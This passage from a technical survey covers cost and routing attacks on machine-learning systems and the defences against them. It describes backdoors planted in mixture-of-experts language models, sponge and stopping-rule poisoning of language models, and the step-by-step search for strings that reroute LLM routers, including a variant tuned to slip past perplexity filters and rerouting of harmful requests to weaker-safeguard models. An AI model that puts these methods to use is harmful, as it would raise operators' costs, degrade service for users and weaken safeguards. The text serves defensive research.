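An auditor who has the original model can learn more. On clean text, the size of the experts' outputs distinguished BadMoE from harmless fine-tuning fairly well, with 55% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Changes in routing did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because the attack leaves the router's weights unchanged. Ranking the experts by how much their weights had changed identified both altered experts. However, harmless fine-tuning changed the weights by similar amounts, so an auditor can use the ranking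 to choose which experts to inspect, but not to prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

Blocking little-used experts is more effective than monitoring them, but it reduces the quality of the model's answers. Wang and colleagues removed every expert whose use fell below the share it would have under even routing, which is 25% for Mixtral and 12.5% for OLMoE. The trigger stopped working, but Mixtral's helpfulness score fell from 5.89 to 3.27 out of 10. This loss is not surprising, because the threshold can remove a large part of the model. A milder version blocked only the least-used experts in each layer, two in Mixtral and eight in OLMoE, and sent their tokens to other experts. The attack's success rate fell to 18% on Mixtral and 0.5% on OLMoE, and helpfulness fell to 5.30 and 4.47. An attacker who expects this defence could train busier experts instead, which worked nearly as well in several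 of the earlier tests.

### Triggers that raise the cost

A planted route can also leave the answer alone and require more computation. EfficFrog, the backdoor for early-exit image classifiers that Chen and colleagues designed, starts by computing a faint pattern that makes the exits unsure about any image. The attacker then trains the network to classify ordinary images correctly at every exit, while minimising

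Σᵢ dᵢ·‖Fᵢ(x + r) − u‖

on images that contain the pattern r. Here Fᵢ is the output of exit i, u gives every label the same probability, and dᵢ is the share of the network's depth that remains after the exit. With exits at 0.3 and 0.6 of the depth, the weights are 0.7 and 0.4. The first exit matters more because an image that stops there never reaches the second.

Chen and colleagues tested 576 combinations of settings and report that the trigger reduced the networks' efficiency by a factor of more than three, with almost no change on ordinary images. DeepSloth's single change for all images had a much smaller effect on most networks, but those networks had not been trained to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on multi-exit networks that needs no trigger. It prevents early exits and increases the computation each layer requires.

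That attack extends sponge poisoning, which *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) introduced for chips that save energy by skipping zeros. For the examples under the attacker's control, training minimises

L − λE,

where L is the usual classification error, E estimates how many internal values are non-zero, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about energy. A larger λ leaves fewer zeros to skip but may reduce accuracy. If the victim checks that energy use stays below a limit, the attacker can tune λ to stay just under it. According to Gu and colleagues, control over 5% to 15% of the training updates raised simulated energy use by up to 57%, with accuracy within 3 percentage points of normal.

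Sponge poisoning affects every input, so an operator who knows the model's normal energy use could notice it. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restricts the increase to images with a trigger. It trains the model to activate a larger share of neurons on triggered images while keeping the share near the clean model's level on other images. These aims conflict because the same weights process both kinds of image. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found that such backdoors can fail to keep energy use low on clean images. In two of their backdoored classifiers, clean images already used 86% and 88% of the energy they would need if no computations were skipped, so a trigger could add at most 16% and 14%.

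Text generation allows a much larger increase. Gu and colleagues cite a poisoning attack in which the trigger stops a language model from producing its end-of-sequence token. It succeeded every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and it survived later safety training. The operator's cap on output length still limits the damage.

### Who could plant these routes

The next table compares what the attacker has to control before deployment.

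| Attack | Access needed | Where an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | Full weights and the ability to fine-tune them | Publishing an altered copy of an open model |
| BadSwitch | Training, and the routing rule in the deployed model | Running the service, or supplying the model with its own code |
| EfficFrog | The training process and a small share of the examples | A company that trains models for others, or a site for sharing models |
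| Sponge poisoning | A share of the training updates | Outsourced or federated training |
| Poisoning of the stopping rule | A small share of the training data | Supplying examples for fine-tuning |

Publishing an altered copy of an open model is the easiest route, because the attacker already has the weights. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found a probable backdoor in a public model on Hugging Face. Gu and colleagues describe SkipSponge, which needs even less work. It changes the biases (constants added inside each layer) of a finished model using less than 1% of the training data, but raises energy use by only 1.4% to 13.1%. Weights alone would not be enough for BadSwitch. If the attacker also supplied the routing rule in the model's code, the attack would resemble the architectural backdoors that copy data between users.

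An attack described as needing only part of the training data may also require changes to the training program. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) assumes control over a percentage of the examples, but the training program must also identify those examples and apply a different objective to them, which someone who only contributes photographs to a dataset cannot arrange. The original sponge poisoning paper left attacks that rely only on a few training samples to future work.

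Federated learning lets an outsider interfere with training more directly. Many participants train copies of a model on their own devices and send the weight changes to a server, which combines them. A dishonest participant controls the training objective on its own device, so it can submit sponge updates without access to the server or anyone else's data. Gu and colleagues describe one attack on such a system, EvoWeight, which raised the power consumption of honest participants' hardware without affecting the model's accuracy.

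## Steering requests between models and through pipelines

Some gates choose between whole models. For example, a device may send an image to a model in a data centre when its own model has low confidence in the result. An attacker who controls this choice can make one request trigger a complete run of another model, or hundreds of runs.

### A router between two language models

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attack routers that estimate the difficulty of each query x with a score S(x). If S(x) is below a threshold τ, the query goes to a cheap, weak model; otherwise it goes to an expensive, strong one. The operator uses sample queries to set τ so that a chosen share of traffic, half in the main experiments, goes to the strong model.

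Suppose the strong model costs 1 cent per query and the weak model 0.1 cent. If half the queries go to each, the average cost is 0.55 cents, and an attack that sends every query to the strong model multiplies it by about 1.8. If only 4% of queries normally go to the strong model, the average is 0.136 cents and the attack multiplies it by more than 7. An attacker may want to raise the operator's bill, or to get the strong model's answers from a service priced on the assumption that the weak model will handle most queries.

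Simply instructing the router to treat a query as complex did not work well. Shafran and colleagues instead search for a short string of tokens to put in front of the query:

1. The string starts as one token repeated.
2. The attacker picks a position at random and tries 32 random tokens there.
3. The attacker keeps whichever version has the highest score, and repeats this up to 100 times.

The attacker's search for a string needs the router's scores but not its gradients. The search scores the string without a query, so the attacker can reuse the result for any query. Adding a query often lowers the score, but usually leaves it above the threshold τ. For example, if τ is 0.5, an easy question might score 0.2, the string 0.9, and the two together 0.7.

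The four open-source routers in the tests estimate difficulty differently. One compares the query with past queries for which people have ranked the models' answers. Another, based on matrix factorisation, combines learned descriptions of the query and of each model. The third is a small BERT classifier, and the fourth is a language model that rates difficulty from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of queries that moved from the weak to the strong model when the attacker had the router's scores. MT-Bench contains open-ended questions, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

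| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No query moved the other way. When the attacker made the string using one router and used it on another, the success rate on MMLU ranged from 16% to 82%, depending on the pair of routers.

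Rerouting improved the answers when the strong model was much better than the weak one. In the main tests, the strong model (Llama-3.1-8B) solved 57% of the mathematics problems and the weak one (a compressed Mixtral) solved 33%. Adding the string of jumbled characters raised the system's accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%. This is higher than the strong model's 57%, so rerouting cannot explain the whole gain. The attack tests used only 100 of the problems, which may have been easier than average. With a version of GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. A few answers began with a remark about the jumbled characters, but most did not mention them.

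### Commercial routers and filters

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues took 40 strings made on the open routers and tested them on commercial services, using 72 MT-Bench questions. On Unify, 79% to 91% of the questions that had gone to the weak model moved to the strong one, and the total cost rose by a factor of about 1.7. On OpenRouter, which sent 96% of the original questions to a Llama model, nine of the 40 strings moved every question to GPT-4o and the others had no effect. Those nine strings raised the cost more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25.

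NotDiamond was more robust. It already sent 82% of the questions to the strong model, and the strings moved only 15% to 21% of the rest there. They also moved 1% to 3% in the other direction, so the strong model's share grew by at most about three percentage points.

The strings look like gibberish, so Shafran and colleagues tested a filter that rejects queries with high perplexity. For one string made against the similarity router, a limit of 55 caught 97% of the altered mathematics problems and 3% of the ordinary ones. They then changed the search to maximise

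S(c) − α·|PPL(c) − ρ|,

where c is the string, PPL(c) its perplexity, ρ the average perplexity of ordinary queries, and α the weight of this second aim. The same limit caught none of the queries with the new string. Over ten such strings per router, an altered mathematics problem had a higher perplexity than an ordinary one only 66% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, avoiding the filter made some of the strings less effective. On MMLU, success against the similarity router fell from 90% to 59%, and against the BERT classifier from 100% to 66%.

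Shafran and colleagues also discuss asking another language model to judge or rephrase each query, but the extra call could cost more than the router saves. An operator could instead look for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. This costs little, but an attacker can open new accounts, and the check could flag honest users who ask harder questions.

### Rerouting in either direction

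In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classify the threats by whether the attacker aims to raise costs, lower answer quality, or weaken safeguards. For the first two, they assume an attacker who intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them. This is a strong assumption, because someone in that position could also change the question itself. For the third, the attacker is the user.

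Zhang and colleagues tested the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. One attack was Shafran and colleagues' search, which Zhang and colleagues call grey-box because it uses only the router's scores. In another, which needs no access to the target router, a language model reads many difficult questions and writes a readable introduction that shares their features. The table gives the share of mathematics problems that each attack moved in the intended direction.

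| Router | To the strong model, search | To the strong model, readable text | To the weak model, search | To the weak model, readable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 89.6% | 79.4% | 71.4% | 17.8% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 62.8% | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 38.8% |
| Language model | 85.8% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 29.8% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that moving queries to the weak model is harder because any added text, especially gibberish, makes a query look more complex. On the language-model router, strings found by a search meant to lower the score raised it slightly on average. The attack worked on the matrix-factorisation router, where accuracy fell from 38% to 15%, close to the weak model's own 14%. Zhang and colleagues also found that rerouting harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards can raise the share of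 unsafe answers.

Readable text also gets past a perplexity filter more easily. On the mathematics problems, average perplexity was 39 for ordinary queries, 44 with the readable text and 113 with a string from the search. However, the readable text added about 250 characters to each query.

Zhang and colleagues train the RerouteGuard detector to judge whether two queries are of the same kind, either both normal or both altered. To classify a new query, the detector pairs it with several known normal ones and takes a majority vote. They report over 99% accuracy, detection of all the existing rerouting attacks they tested, and an average false-positive rate below 2.5%.

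If one query in 1,000 were hostile, a false-positive rate of 2.5% would produce about 25 false alarms for each hostile query caught. Sending suspicious queries to the weak model would harm honest users less than rejecting them, but it would help an attacker who wants the weak model. The perfect detection rate applies to existing attacks. An attacker who can query the detector could try to include its output in the search, as Shafran and colleagues did with perplexity.

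### Filling a shared cloud queue

Rerouting a query to a stronger model can also delay other users if that model has limited capacity. DeepSloth tested a device that forwards uncertain images to a data centre, but left out the time requests spend in the server's queue. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulates that queue using processing times measured on real hardware.

In one system, a small network on the device classifies an image in 1.3 milliseconds. If its two highest class probabilities differ by less than 0.72, the device forwards the image to a larger network, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. An attack on this system changes the image to narrow the difference between the two probabilities, so that the device forwards it.

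Gu and colleagues used the device's model weights to alter images, which raised the share it forwarded from 46.3% to 99.9%. Changes computed on a different network raised the share to 69.4%. An attacker who could see only whether the device forwarded an image, and could try up to 30 random changes, raised it to 88.5%. On a separate set of images, applying the same change to every image raised the share from 45.9% to 78.8%.

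An attacker with access to the weights could make the device forward nearly every image, even when each colour value could change by only 1 out of 255. But the device already forwards almost half of ordinary images, so an attacker who knows which ones and can choose what to submit does not need to change any.

If users send Λ requests per second and a fraction φ of them are hostile, the server receives

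λ = Λ·((1 − φ)·q_b + φ·q_a)

forwarded requests per second, where q_b and q_a are the shares of benign and hostile requests that the device forwards. With 50 requests per second and no attack, this is 50 × 0.46 = 23. The server can process about 36.5 per second, so it is busy 63% of the time. If half of the requests are hostile and the device forwards all of those, the server receives 50 × (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 1) = 36.5 per second and has no spare capacity. The number of requests that users send has not changed.

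Waiting time grows much faster than load because requests arrive irregularly, and a busy server has little idle time in which to clear a backlog. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is

ρ / (μ·(1 − ρ)),

where μ is the number of requests the server can process per second and ρ = λ/μ is the load. At a load of 0.63 the average wait is about 47 milliseconds, and at 0.93 it is about 364. The load has risen by about half and the wait nearly eightfold.

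The simulation by Gu and colleagues shows the same pattern. Without an attack, 99% of admitted benign requests finished within 166 milliseconds. That time rose to about 830 milliseconds when 40% of requests were hostile, and to 1,737 when half were. It then levelled off at about 1.75 seconds (64 × 27.4 milliseconds) because the server holds at most 64 requests and rejects any beyond that.

The roughly tenfold increase in delay depends on how close the server was to its limit. The attack only doubles the average computation per hostile request. If the server were twice as fast, the simple model would give an average wait of about 6 milliseconds without the attack and 14 with it. Other simulated arrival patterns gave increases of 2.3 to 12.8 times. The measurements exclude network delay.

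### Deciding whom the server admits

The cleaning methods described with the early-exit defences failed in this same system against attackers who expected them. They also lowered the device's accuracy on ordinary images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of those images it forwarded by up to 7.5 points. Gu and colleagues therefore propose Bounded Escalation, which limits the requests that reach the server. It combines a limit per account, queue places reserved for authenticated users, and priority for those users. An optional limit is shared by all unauthenticated users. If the server rejects a request, the user receives the device's own answer.

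The table gives simulated results for an attacker who spreads 25 forwarded requests per second over 250 unauthenticated accounts. Each delay is the 99th percentile for admitted benign requests.

| Defence | Delay for authenticated users | Delay for all benign users | Benign unauthenticated requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
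| Priority for authenticated users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the shared limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The per-account limit fails because each hostile account forwards only 0.1 requests per second, well below the permitted 0.69. Priority protects authenticated users but makes the others wait much longer. The shared limit reduces everyone's delay, but partly by rejecting half of the forwarded requests from honest users who have not authenticated. Those requests then get the device's answers instead, which Gu and colleagues estimate would lower accuracy across all honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%. Whether this loss of accuracy is better than a long delay depends on the application.

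### Choosing the path through a pipeline

In a pipeline, one model's output can trigger many runs of another. The traffic-monitoring pipeline in *AESOP* starts with a detector that finds objects in a video frame. Each person goes to a recognition model and each car to a plate reader. The total computation is the sum of nᵥ·cᵥ over all components v, where nᵥ is the number of items that reach a component and cᵥ is its computation per item.

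Older attacks on detectors create as many phantom objects as possible, but a phantom object adds little computation if no later model processes it. The AESOP attack estimates how much each component's computation could increase, adds up the increases along each path through the pipeline, and picks the path with the highest total. It then changes the image to create objects that follow this path, giving the most weight to the components that add the most to the total.

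The next table gives the factor by which white-box attacks increased the number of operations, and AESOP's effect on delay. The baseline is the best of three attacks on the detector alone, using the same images and the same limits on how much they could be changed.

| Pipeline | Operations, best detector attack | Operations, AESOP | Delay, AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103 | 329 | 303 |
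| Wildlife cameras | 22 | 2,028 | 419 |
| Smart-home alerts | 7.5 | 870 | 2.0 |
| Expressway surveillance | 117 | 2,408 | 263 |
| Missing-child alerts | 112 | 622 | 4.9 |

The effect of phantom objects depends on their path through the pipeline. In the wildlife pipeline, only animals that the detector labels as elephants go to a second classifier, so phantom animals of other kinds add little work. One of the older attacks slightly reduced the total computation. In the smart-home and missing-child pipelines, the delay grew much less than the computation because most of the normal running time goes to a language model, whose input is a summary of limited size regardless of how many objects the detector reports.

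These factors are large partly because ordinary images trigger little computation. In the traffic pipeline, the average image contained 1.7 people and 0.25 cars before the attack, and up to about a thousand phantom objects after it. The five pipelines used untrained or partly trained models, so the factors are weak evidence about deployed systems.

*AESOP* attributes the 20-fold advantage on the expressway pipeline entirely to where the attack aims, but tests on two other pipelines suggest that ranking the paths matters less than this implies. On the traffic pipeline, promoting all relevant kinds of object equally multiplied computation by 412, while targeting cars multiplied it by 983. On the wildlife pipeline, the factors were 1,915 and 2,029. Most of the gain over detector attacks therefore came from creating any objects that later models would process. The table's figure of 329 for traffic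 appears to come from an attack on the person path, because the same measurements appear under that name in the later test.

The path with the most computation is not always the slowest. In the traffic pipeline, targeting cars multiplied delay by 87, while targeting people multiplied it by 305 with a third as much computation as targeting cars. *AESOP* explains that the system processed the many small recognition tasks largely one after another. An attacker who wants to cause delay would therefore have to rank the paths by time.

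The grey-box attacker knows the pipeline's layout and can time each component. Published operation counts for the component models are usually enough to rank the paths. The attacker computes the image changes on a substitute detector. On two other detectors, these changes multiplied computation by 3.6 to 58 and delay by up to 19, though the missing-child pipeline ran about a quarter faster than usual. The factor of 58 came from a small detector on the expressway pipeline. A larger detector performed about twice as many operations under the same attack, but its factor was only 16 because it also uses more computation on ordinary images.

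### Lost throughput or lost detections

*AESOP* also tests a traffic pipeline with fully trained models. On ten attacked images, the number of plate-reading tasks rose from 6 to 9,315, and throughput fell from 0.578 images per second to 0.006. Raising the detector's confidence threshold still left 5,576 tasks, because the attack makes the detector report phantom cars with high confidence. Adding batch processing to the higher threshold raised throughput only to 0.018 images per second.

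Limiting the queue between components to 100 items had a much larger effect. With batching, throughput recovered to 0.354 images per second, but the pipeline dropped 9,011 of the 9,315 plate-reading tasks (96.7%). An operator who monitored only throughput would see most of the service restored and miss the dropped tasks. *AESOP* infers that the pipeline would drop real cars at the same rate, since the queue handles them the same way as phantoms. But nearly all the dropped tasks were phantoms, and the loss of real cars would depend on how full the queue was when they arrived.

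An attacker who controls a small share of the traffic can still slow the pipeline. One attacked image among 100 reduced throughput from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second. Against that single image, batching and a higher confidence threshold together restored throughput to 0.69, although the plate reader still did about 13 times its usual number of tasks. A filter trained to recognise attacked images caught it in three of five runs. With ten attacked images among 100, throughput fell to 0.037 without a defence, and batching and the higher threshold together raised it only to 0.11.

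*AESOP* proposes three path-level defences but does not test them. The first is a work budget for each path, based on its usual share of traffic. If the operator applied it to each image, for example by allowing at most 20 plate readings per frame, a hostile frame could not use up the places that later frames need. However, some plates in a crowded but genuine frame might go unread. The limit would have to apply before the plate reader runs because, as Gu, Gao and colleagues point out in their survey, capping a stage's results does not limit the work that enters it.

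The second defence looks for unusual path use across many images, such as a sudden rise in plate readings per frame. This uses more evidence than a filter that examines each image separately, but a real traffic jam could look similar, and a single hostile image can do its damage before the average changes. The third defence records each item's source and allows the item into a compute-heavy path only if that source is trusted enough. This could keep an unknown uploader out of those paths, but an attacker who takes over a trusted camera would have the same access as the camera, so the operator would still need to limit trusted sources.

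## Defences that apply across mechanisms

Limiting the number of plate readings per frame or the length of an answer bounds the work an input can cause, whatever the attacker did to it. Other general defences give different guarantees. A network can run the same operations on every input, a certificate can establish that small changes to a text will not change the answer, and a designer can put an essential function where no gate can skip it.

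### Limiting what enters a stage

In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits the items that enter a stage, from an emission cap, which limits the results that leave it. The difference matters in object detectors, which first propose many overlapping boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the most confident box, discards the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. In common implementations, the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of proposed boxes, so several attacks make the detector propose thousands of boxes for objects that do not exist.

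The software for YOLO, a popular family of detectors, has an adjustable limit on how many detections it reports per image. In tests discussed in the survey, Monteuuis and colleagues lowered this limit from 300 to 10. Under four published attacks, the number of reported boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 reported for ordinary images. But the software applies the limit after NMS has finished, so the result does not show that NMS did any less work. The lower limit would also have kept the count at 10 or below under any attack.

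Suppose an attack produces 10,000 candidate boxes. Comparing every pair during non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes about 50 million comparisons, whether the software then reports 300 boxes or 10. Passing only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates to NMS lowers the maximum to about 500,000. The computer still has to produce and sort all 10,000 candidates, because a cap limits only the work that comes after it.

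An emission cap limits a stage's own work if the stage stops when it reaches the cap. In the example, NMS could stop after keeping ten boxes, which would take at most about 100,000 comparisons, but the tested software computes the full result before truncating it. Text generation stops at its limit, and each output token takes one pass, so a limit on output length also limits the work of generating the answer, but not the work of processing a long prompt.

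A cap also has to be low enough to take effect. The YOLO software accepts at most 30,000 candidates for NMS, but YOLOv5 can propose only 25,000 and YOLOv8 only 8,000, so this cap never applies. The models' own limits matter more, since attacks can delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second when NMS runs on an ordinary processor.

### Work that builds up over time

Limiting the number of boxes a detector reports helps the next stage, but it may not be enough. Tracking software follows objects through a video by comparing each new detection with the objects it already follows, called tracks. It keeps a track for some time after the object disappears, in case the object returns, and an attack called SlowTrack exploits this to make tracks build up. If the detector is limited to D boxes per frame and unmatched tracks survive for R frames, an attacker can build up about R·D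 tracks, and each new frame then takes about R·D² comparisons. With D = 100 and R = 30, this is 3,000 tracks and 300,000 comparisons per frame.

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the cap inside the tracker, where it limits both the tracks and the detections that enter each round of comparisons. In tests on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles and robots, SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds per frame. The cap alone reduced this time to 12.6 milliseconds. TrackShield also limits new tracks and deletes doubtful ones when the counts look abnormal, which reduced the time to 6.3 milliseconds. The 99th-percentile delay of the whole pipeline fell from 190.9 to 48.8 milliseconds.

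TrackShield keeps the tracker responsive but does not recover the accuracy lost to phantom objects. It also limits only the comparisons. In a different tracker, which examines each object's appearance before the capped stage, the appearance step still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking under attack. SlowTrack's images were computed against the undefended pipeline, so the tests do not measure how well the additional measures would work against an attacker who expected them. The cap would still limit the number of comparisons against such an attacker.

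### Why an attacker can evade a filter but not a cap

A filter has to classify each input as hostile or harmless, and an attacker can search for inputs that it misclassifies. The survey by Gu and colleagues cites an attack on reasoning models, ReasoningBomb, that got past three such filters 98.4% to 99.8% of the time. A limit on reasoning tokens doesn't depend on classifying the input, so an attacker who knows the exact limit can use all the tokens it allows but no more.

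Only software outside the model that stops generation at a set limit can guarantee a maximum length. A model told to reason briefly may still reason at length, and a hostile user may remove the instruction. Training can shorten reasoning but doesn't guarantee a maximum. For example, CoT-Valve reduced the average reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens, but an attacker might still find a prompt that leads to thousands.

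An attacker can also send many requests that each stay within the limit. Bounded Escalation, the defence for a shared cloud queue described earlier, handles this with token buckets, where a "token" is a permit to send one request. A bucket starts with b permits and gains r more per second, so in W seconds it can admit at most

b + r·W

requests. With one bucket per account, the total grows with the number of accounts. At 0.69 permits per second, 250 accounts could together send about 10,350 requests per minute, plus their initial permits, while the server can process about 2,190. The optional shared bucket in the tests by Gu and colleagues started with 20 permits and gained 14.95 per second. It would admit at most 917 requests in the first minute, however many accounts the attacker opened.

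Limits on separate stages can also multiply. If each of three stages may produce 20 items for every item it receives, one input can produce 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 items without exceeding any stage's limit. An operator therefore needs a budget for the whole request as well as limits on individual stages. The path budgets proposed for pipelines are one example of such a budget.

### What a cap costs honest users

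A cap treats a difficult honest input like a hostile one. The limit of ten boxes matched the highest number of objects in any test photograph, but it would discard real pedestrians and cars in a busy street. TrackShield lowered the standard tracking score on ordinary video by 1.06 points, from about 57, and its most aggressive setting lowered it to 14.7. The survey describes a simpler cap between the detector and the tracker. It removed almost all of an attack's slowdown for one detector but let through only 42% of the detections on ordinary video.

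Limits work best where the operator knows in advance the most work a legitimate input can need. A road scene has a plausible maximum number of cars, but nobody knows how much reasoning the next legitimate question will need. The operator also has to decide what happens at the limit. Bounded Escalation can fall back on the device's own answer, but a language model that reaches its limit mid-reasoning may have nothing useful to return. Users or observers may also be able to tell that a request reached the limit, which reveals something about its content.

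An operator can avoid unnecessary harm by calculating how much extra work the system can tolerate. Suppose a pipeline normally takes time T and has to finish within a deadline D, and one stage accounts for a share f of T. The survey shows that, if the stages run one after another, the pipeline misses its deadline only if this stage becomes slower by a factor greater than

1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

Suppose the pipeline ordinarily takes T = 40 milliseconds, its deadline is D = 100 milliseconds, and the stage accounts for a quarter of the ordinary time (f = 0.25). The stage can then take up to 1 + 1.5/0.25 = 7 times as long as usual, or 70 milliseconds instead of 10, before the pipeline is late. A cap at twice the ordinary work would therefore reject difficult inputs that the system had time to process. But if other users' requests share the stage's queue, the operator also has to allow for the time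 those requests spend waiting.

### Running the same operations on every input

Making a stage do the same computation for every input stops an attacker from changing how much work that stage does, but it protects only that stage. Some newer object detectors work this way. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes one, RT-DETR, that always produces 300 predictions and does not need NMS. An attack can make more of these predictions look like objects, but the detector evaluates all 300 either way. In the paper's tests, detection time stayed within 1% of normal under attack. The extra work fell on the tracker, whose running time still depends on the number of detections. With image changes of up to 32 out of 255 per colour value, the whole pipeline became up to 13.5 times slower. With changes of up to 8, it became at most 1.5 times slower with one common tracker, and missed no deadlines.

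The three-exit network from the early-exit section illustrates the drawbacks of fixed computation. Its exits are at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 of the full computation, where 70%, 20% and 10% of ordinary inputs stop, respectively. Suppose a machine can process 100 inputs per second when every input runs in full, and the network classifies the hardest tenth of inputs with 85% accuracy at the last exit but only 60% at the second. The operator could run every input in full, stop every input at the second exit, or let each user send at most 15% of their inputs to the last exit and stop the rest at the second.

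| Policy | Inputs per second, ordinary | Inputs per second, all hostile | Accuracy lost on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 233 | 100 | None |
| Every input runs in full | 100 | 100 | None |
| Every input stops by the second exit | 256 | 167 | 2.5 points |
| At most 15% of each user's inputs run in full | 233 | 152 | None for a typical user |

Running the full network on every input cuts ordinary capacity by more than half and does not raise capacity under attack. The 15% quota keeps all the ordinary capacity and raises capacity under attack by half, but it lowers accuracy for users with unusually difficult inputs. For example, if 40% of a night camera's images are hard, the quota stops computation early on 25% of its images, and its accuracy falls by 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 points.

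Fixed computation is more useful against leakage. In this example, an observer who sees where an ordinary input exits learns about 1.16 bits on average. Stopping every input by the second exit reduces this only to 0.88 bits, because the observer can still distinguish the first exit from the second. Running every input in full reduces the leakage from the choice of exit to zero. Even with a fixed number of operations, running time can still vary with memory access and other activity on the machine.

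Fixing the number of operations is not enough to protect a mixture-of-experts model. Top-k selection already sends every token to the same number of experts, but the choice of experts can still overload one device or reveal the text. To remove that choice, Mixtral would have to run all eight experts for every token instead of two, quadrupling the expert computation. An operator might accept this for a few sensitive requests, but it would eliminate the computational savings that are the main reason to use such a model.

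### Certifying the route and the answer

A certificate is a statement that no change to the input within a given size can alter the model's answer. The margin calculation for a single router gives one kind of certificate but is hard to extend through many layers. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses randomised smoothing, which estimates a model's stability by running it many times on randomly altered copies of the input.

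For text, the method hides random words and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Suppose a text has n words, each copy shows s of them, and an attacker replaces d words. The probability that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Copies that show none of the replaced words are identical to copies of the original text, so the model answers them in the same way. The attacker can therefore change each label's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the leading label's share exceeds every other share by more than 2Δ, it still wins.

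Suppose a text has 20 words and each copy shows two of them. If the attacker replaces four words, Δ is 1 − 120/190, or about 0.37. If "positive" gets 90% of the votes and "negative" 10%, the gap of 0.8 is larger than 2 × 0.37, so "positive" still wins. With five replaced words, Δ rises to 0.45 and the guarantee fails, because 2 × 0.45 is larger than 0.8. The certified radius of this text is therefore four words.

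CertMoE applies the same idea to the routes. In tests on two models, altering the input changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens, so requiring exactly the same experts would be too strict. Instead, for each layer, the method counts which K experts the text uses most in each masked copy. It then forms a pool of the Z experts that appear most often in these counts, where Z is larger than K. The pool is certified if

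min q (top K experts) − max q (experts outside the pool) > 2βΔ,

where q is the share of copies in which an expert is among the K most used. The factor β, at most 1, reflects how often the model selects an expert when a replaced word is visible. Suppose K is 2, a layer has five experts with q values of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.05 and 0, and 2βΔ is 0.2. Exact stability would compare the second expert with the third, and the gap of 0.05 is too small. A pool of three experts compares the second with the fourth, and the gap of 0.60 is large enough.

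The method next restricts each layer's router to its pool and applies randomised smoothing to the answers of this smaller network, with a factor γ in place of β. The final radius is the smallest of all the radii:

d = min(d₁, …, d_L, d_sub),

where L is the number of MoE layers and d_sub is the radius for the smaller network's answer. If three layers have radii of 4, 2 and 5 words and the answer has a radius of 3, the final radius is 2.

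Each radius comes from random samples, so it could be wrong by chance. If this probability is α for each layer and δ for the answer, the probability that all the certificates hold is at least

1 − Lα − δ,

because the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. With 16 layers, α = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the confidence is 1 − 0.016 − 0.01 = 0.974. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a lower confidence of 0.90.

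### How well the certificates held

Wang and colleagues report the share of texts that received a certificate and the share of certificates that an attack then violated. An attack violates a certificate if it changes the majority answer while replacing no more words than the radius allows. They do not report average radii or certified accuracy, because they consider these measures misleading if a model's route can change. The table compares ordinary smoothing (a method called RanMASK) with CertMoE on 100 texts per task.

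| Model | Task | Certified, RanMASK → CertMoE | Violated, RanMASK → CertMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Film reviews | 94% → 64% | 33.0% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Film reviews | 89% → 44% | 39.3% → 9.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Film reviews | 94% → 38% | 36.2% → 0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | News topics | 89% → 78% | 10.1% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | News topics | 72% → 31% | 30.1% → 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | News topics | 89% → 27% | 7.9% → 0% |

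CertMoE's certificates are much more reliable than RanMASK's, partly because CertMoE issues fewer of them. On film reviews with Phi-3.5-MoE, all 38 of CertMoE's certificates held under the attacks, compared with about 60 of RanMASK's. CertMoE therefore also withheld certificates from some texts whose classification the attacks could not change.

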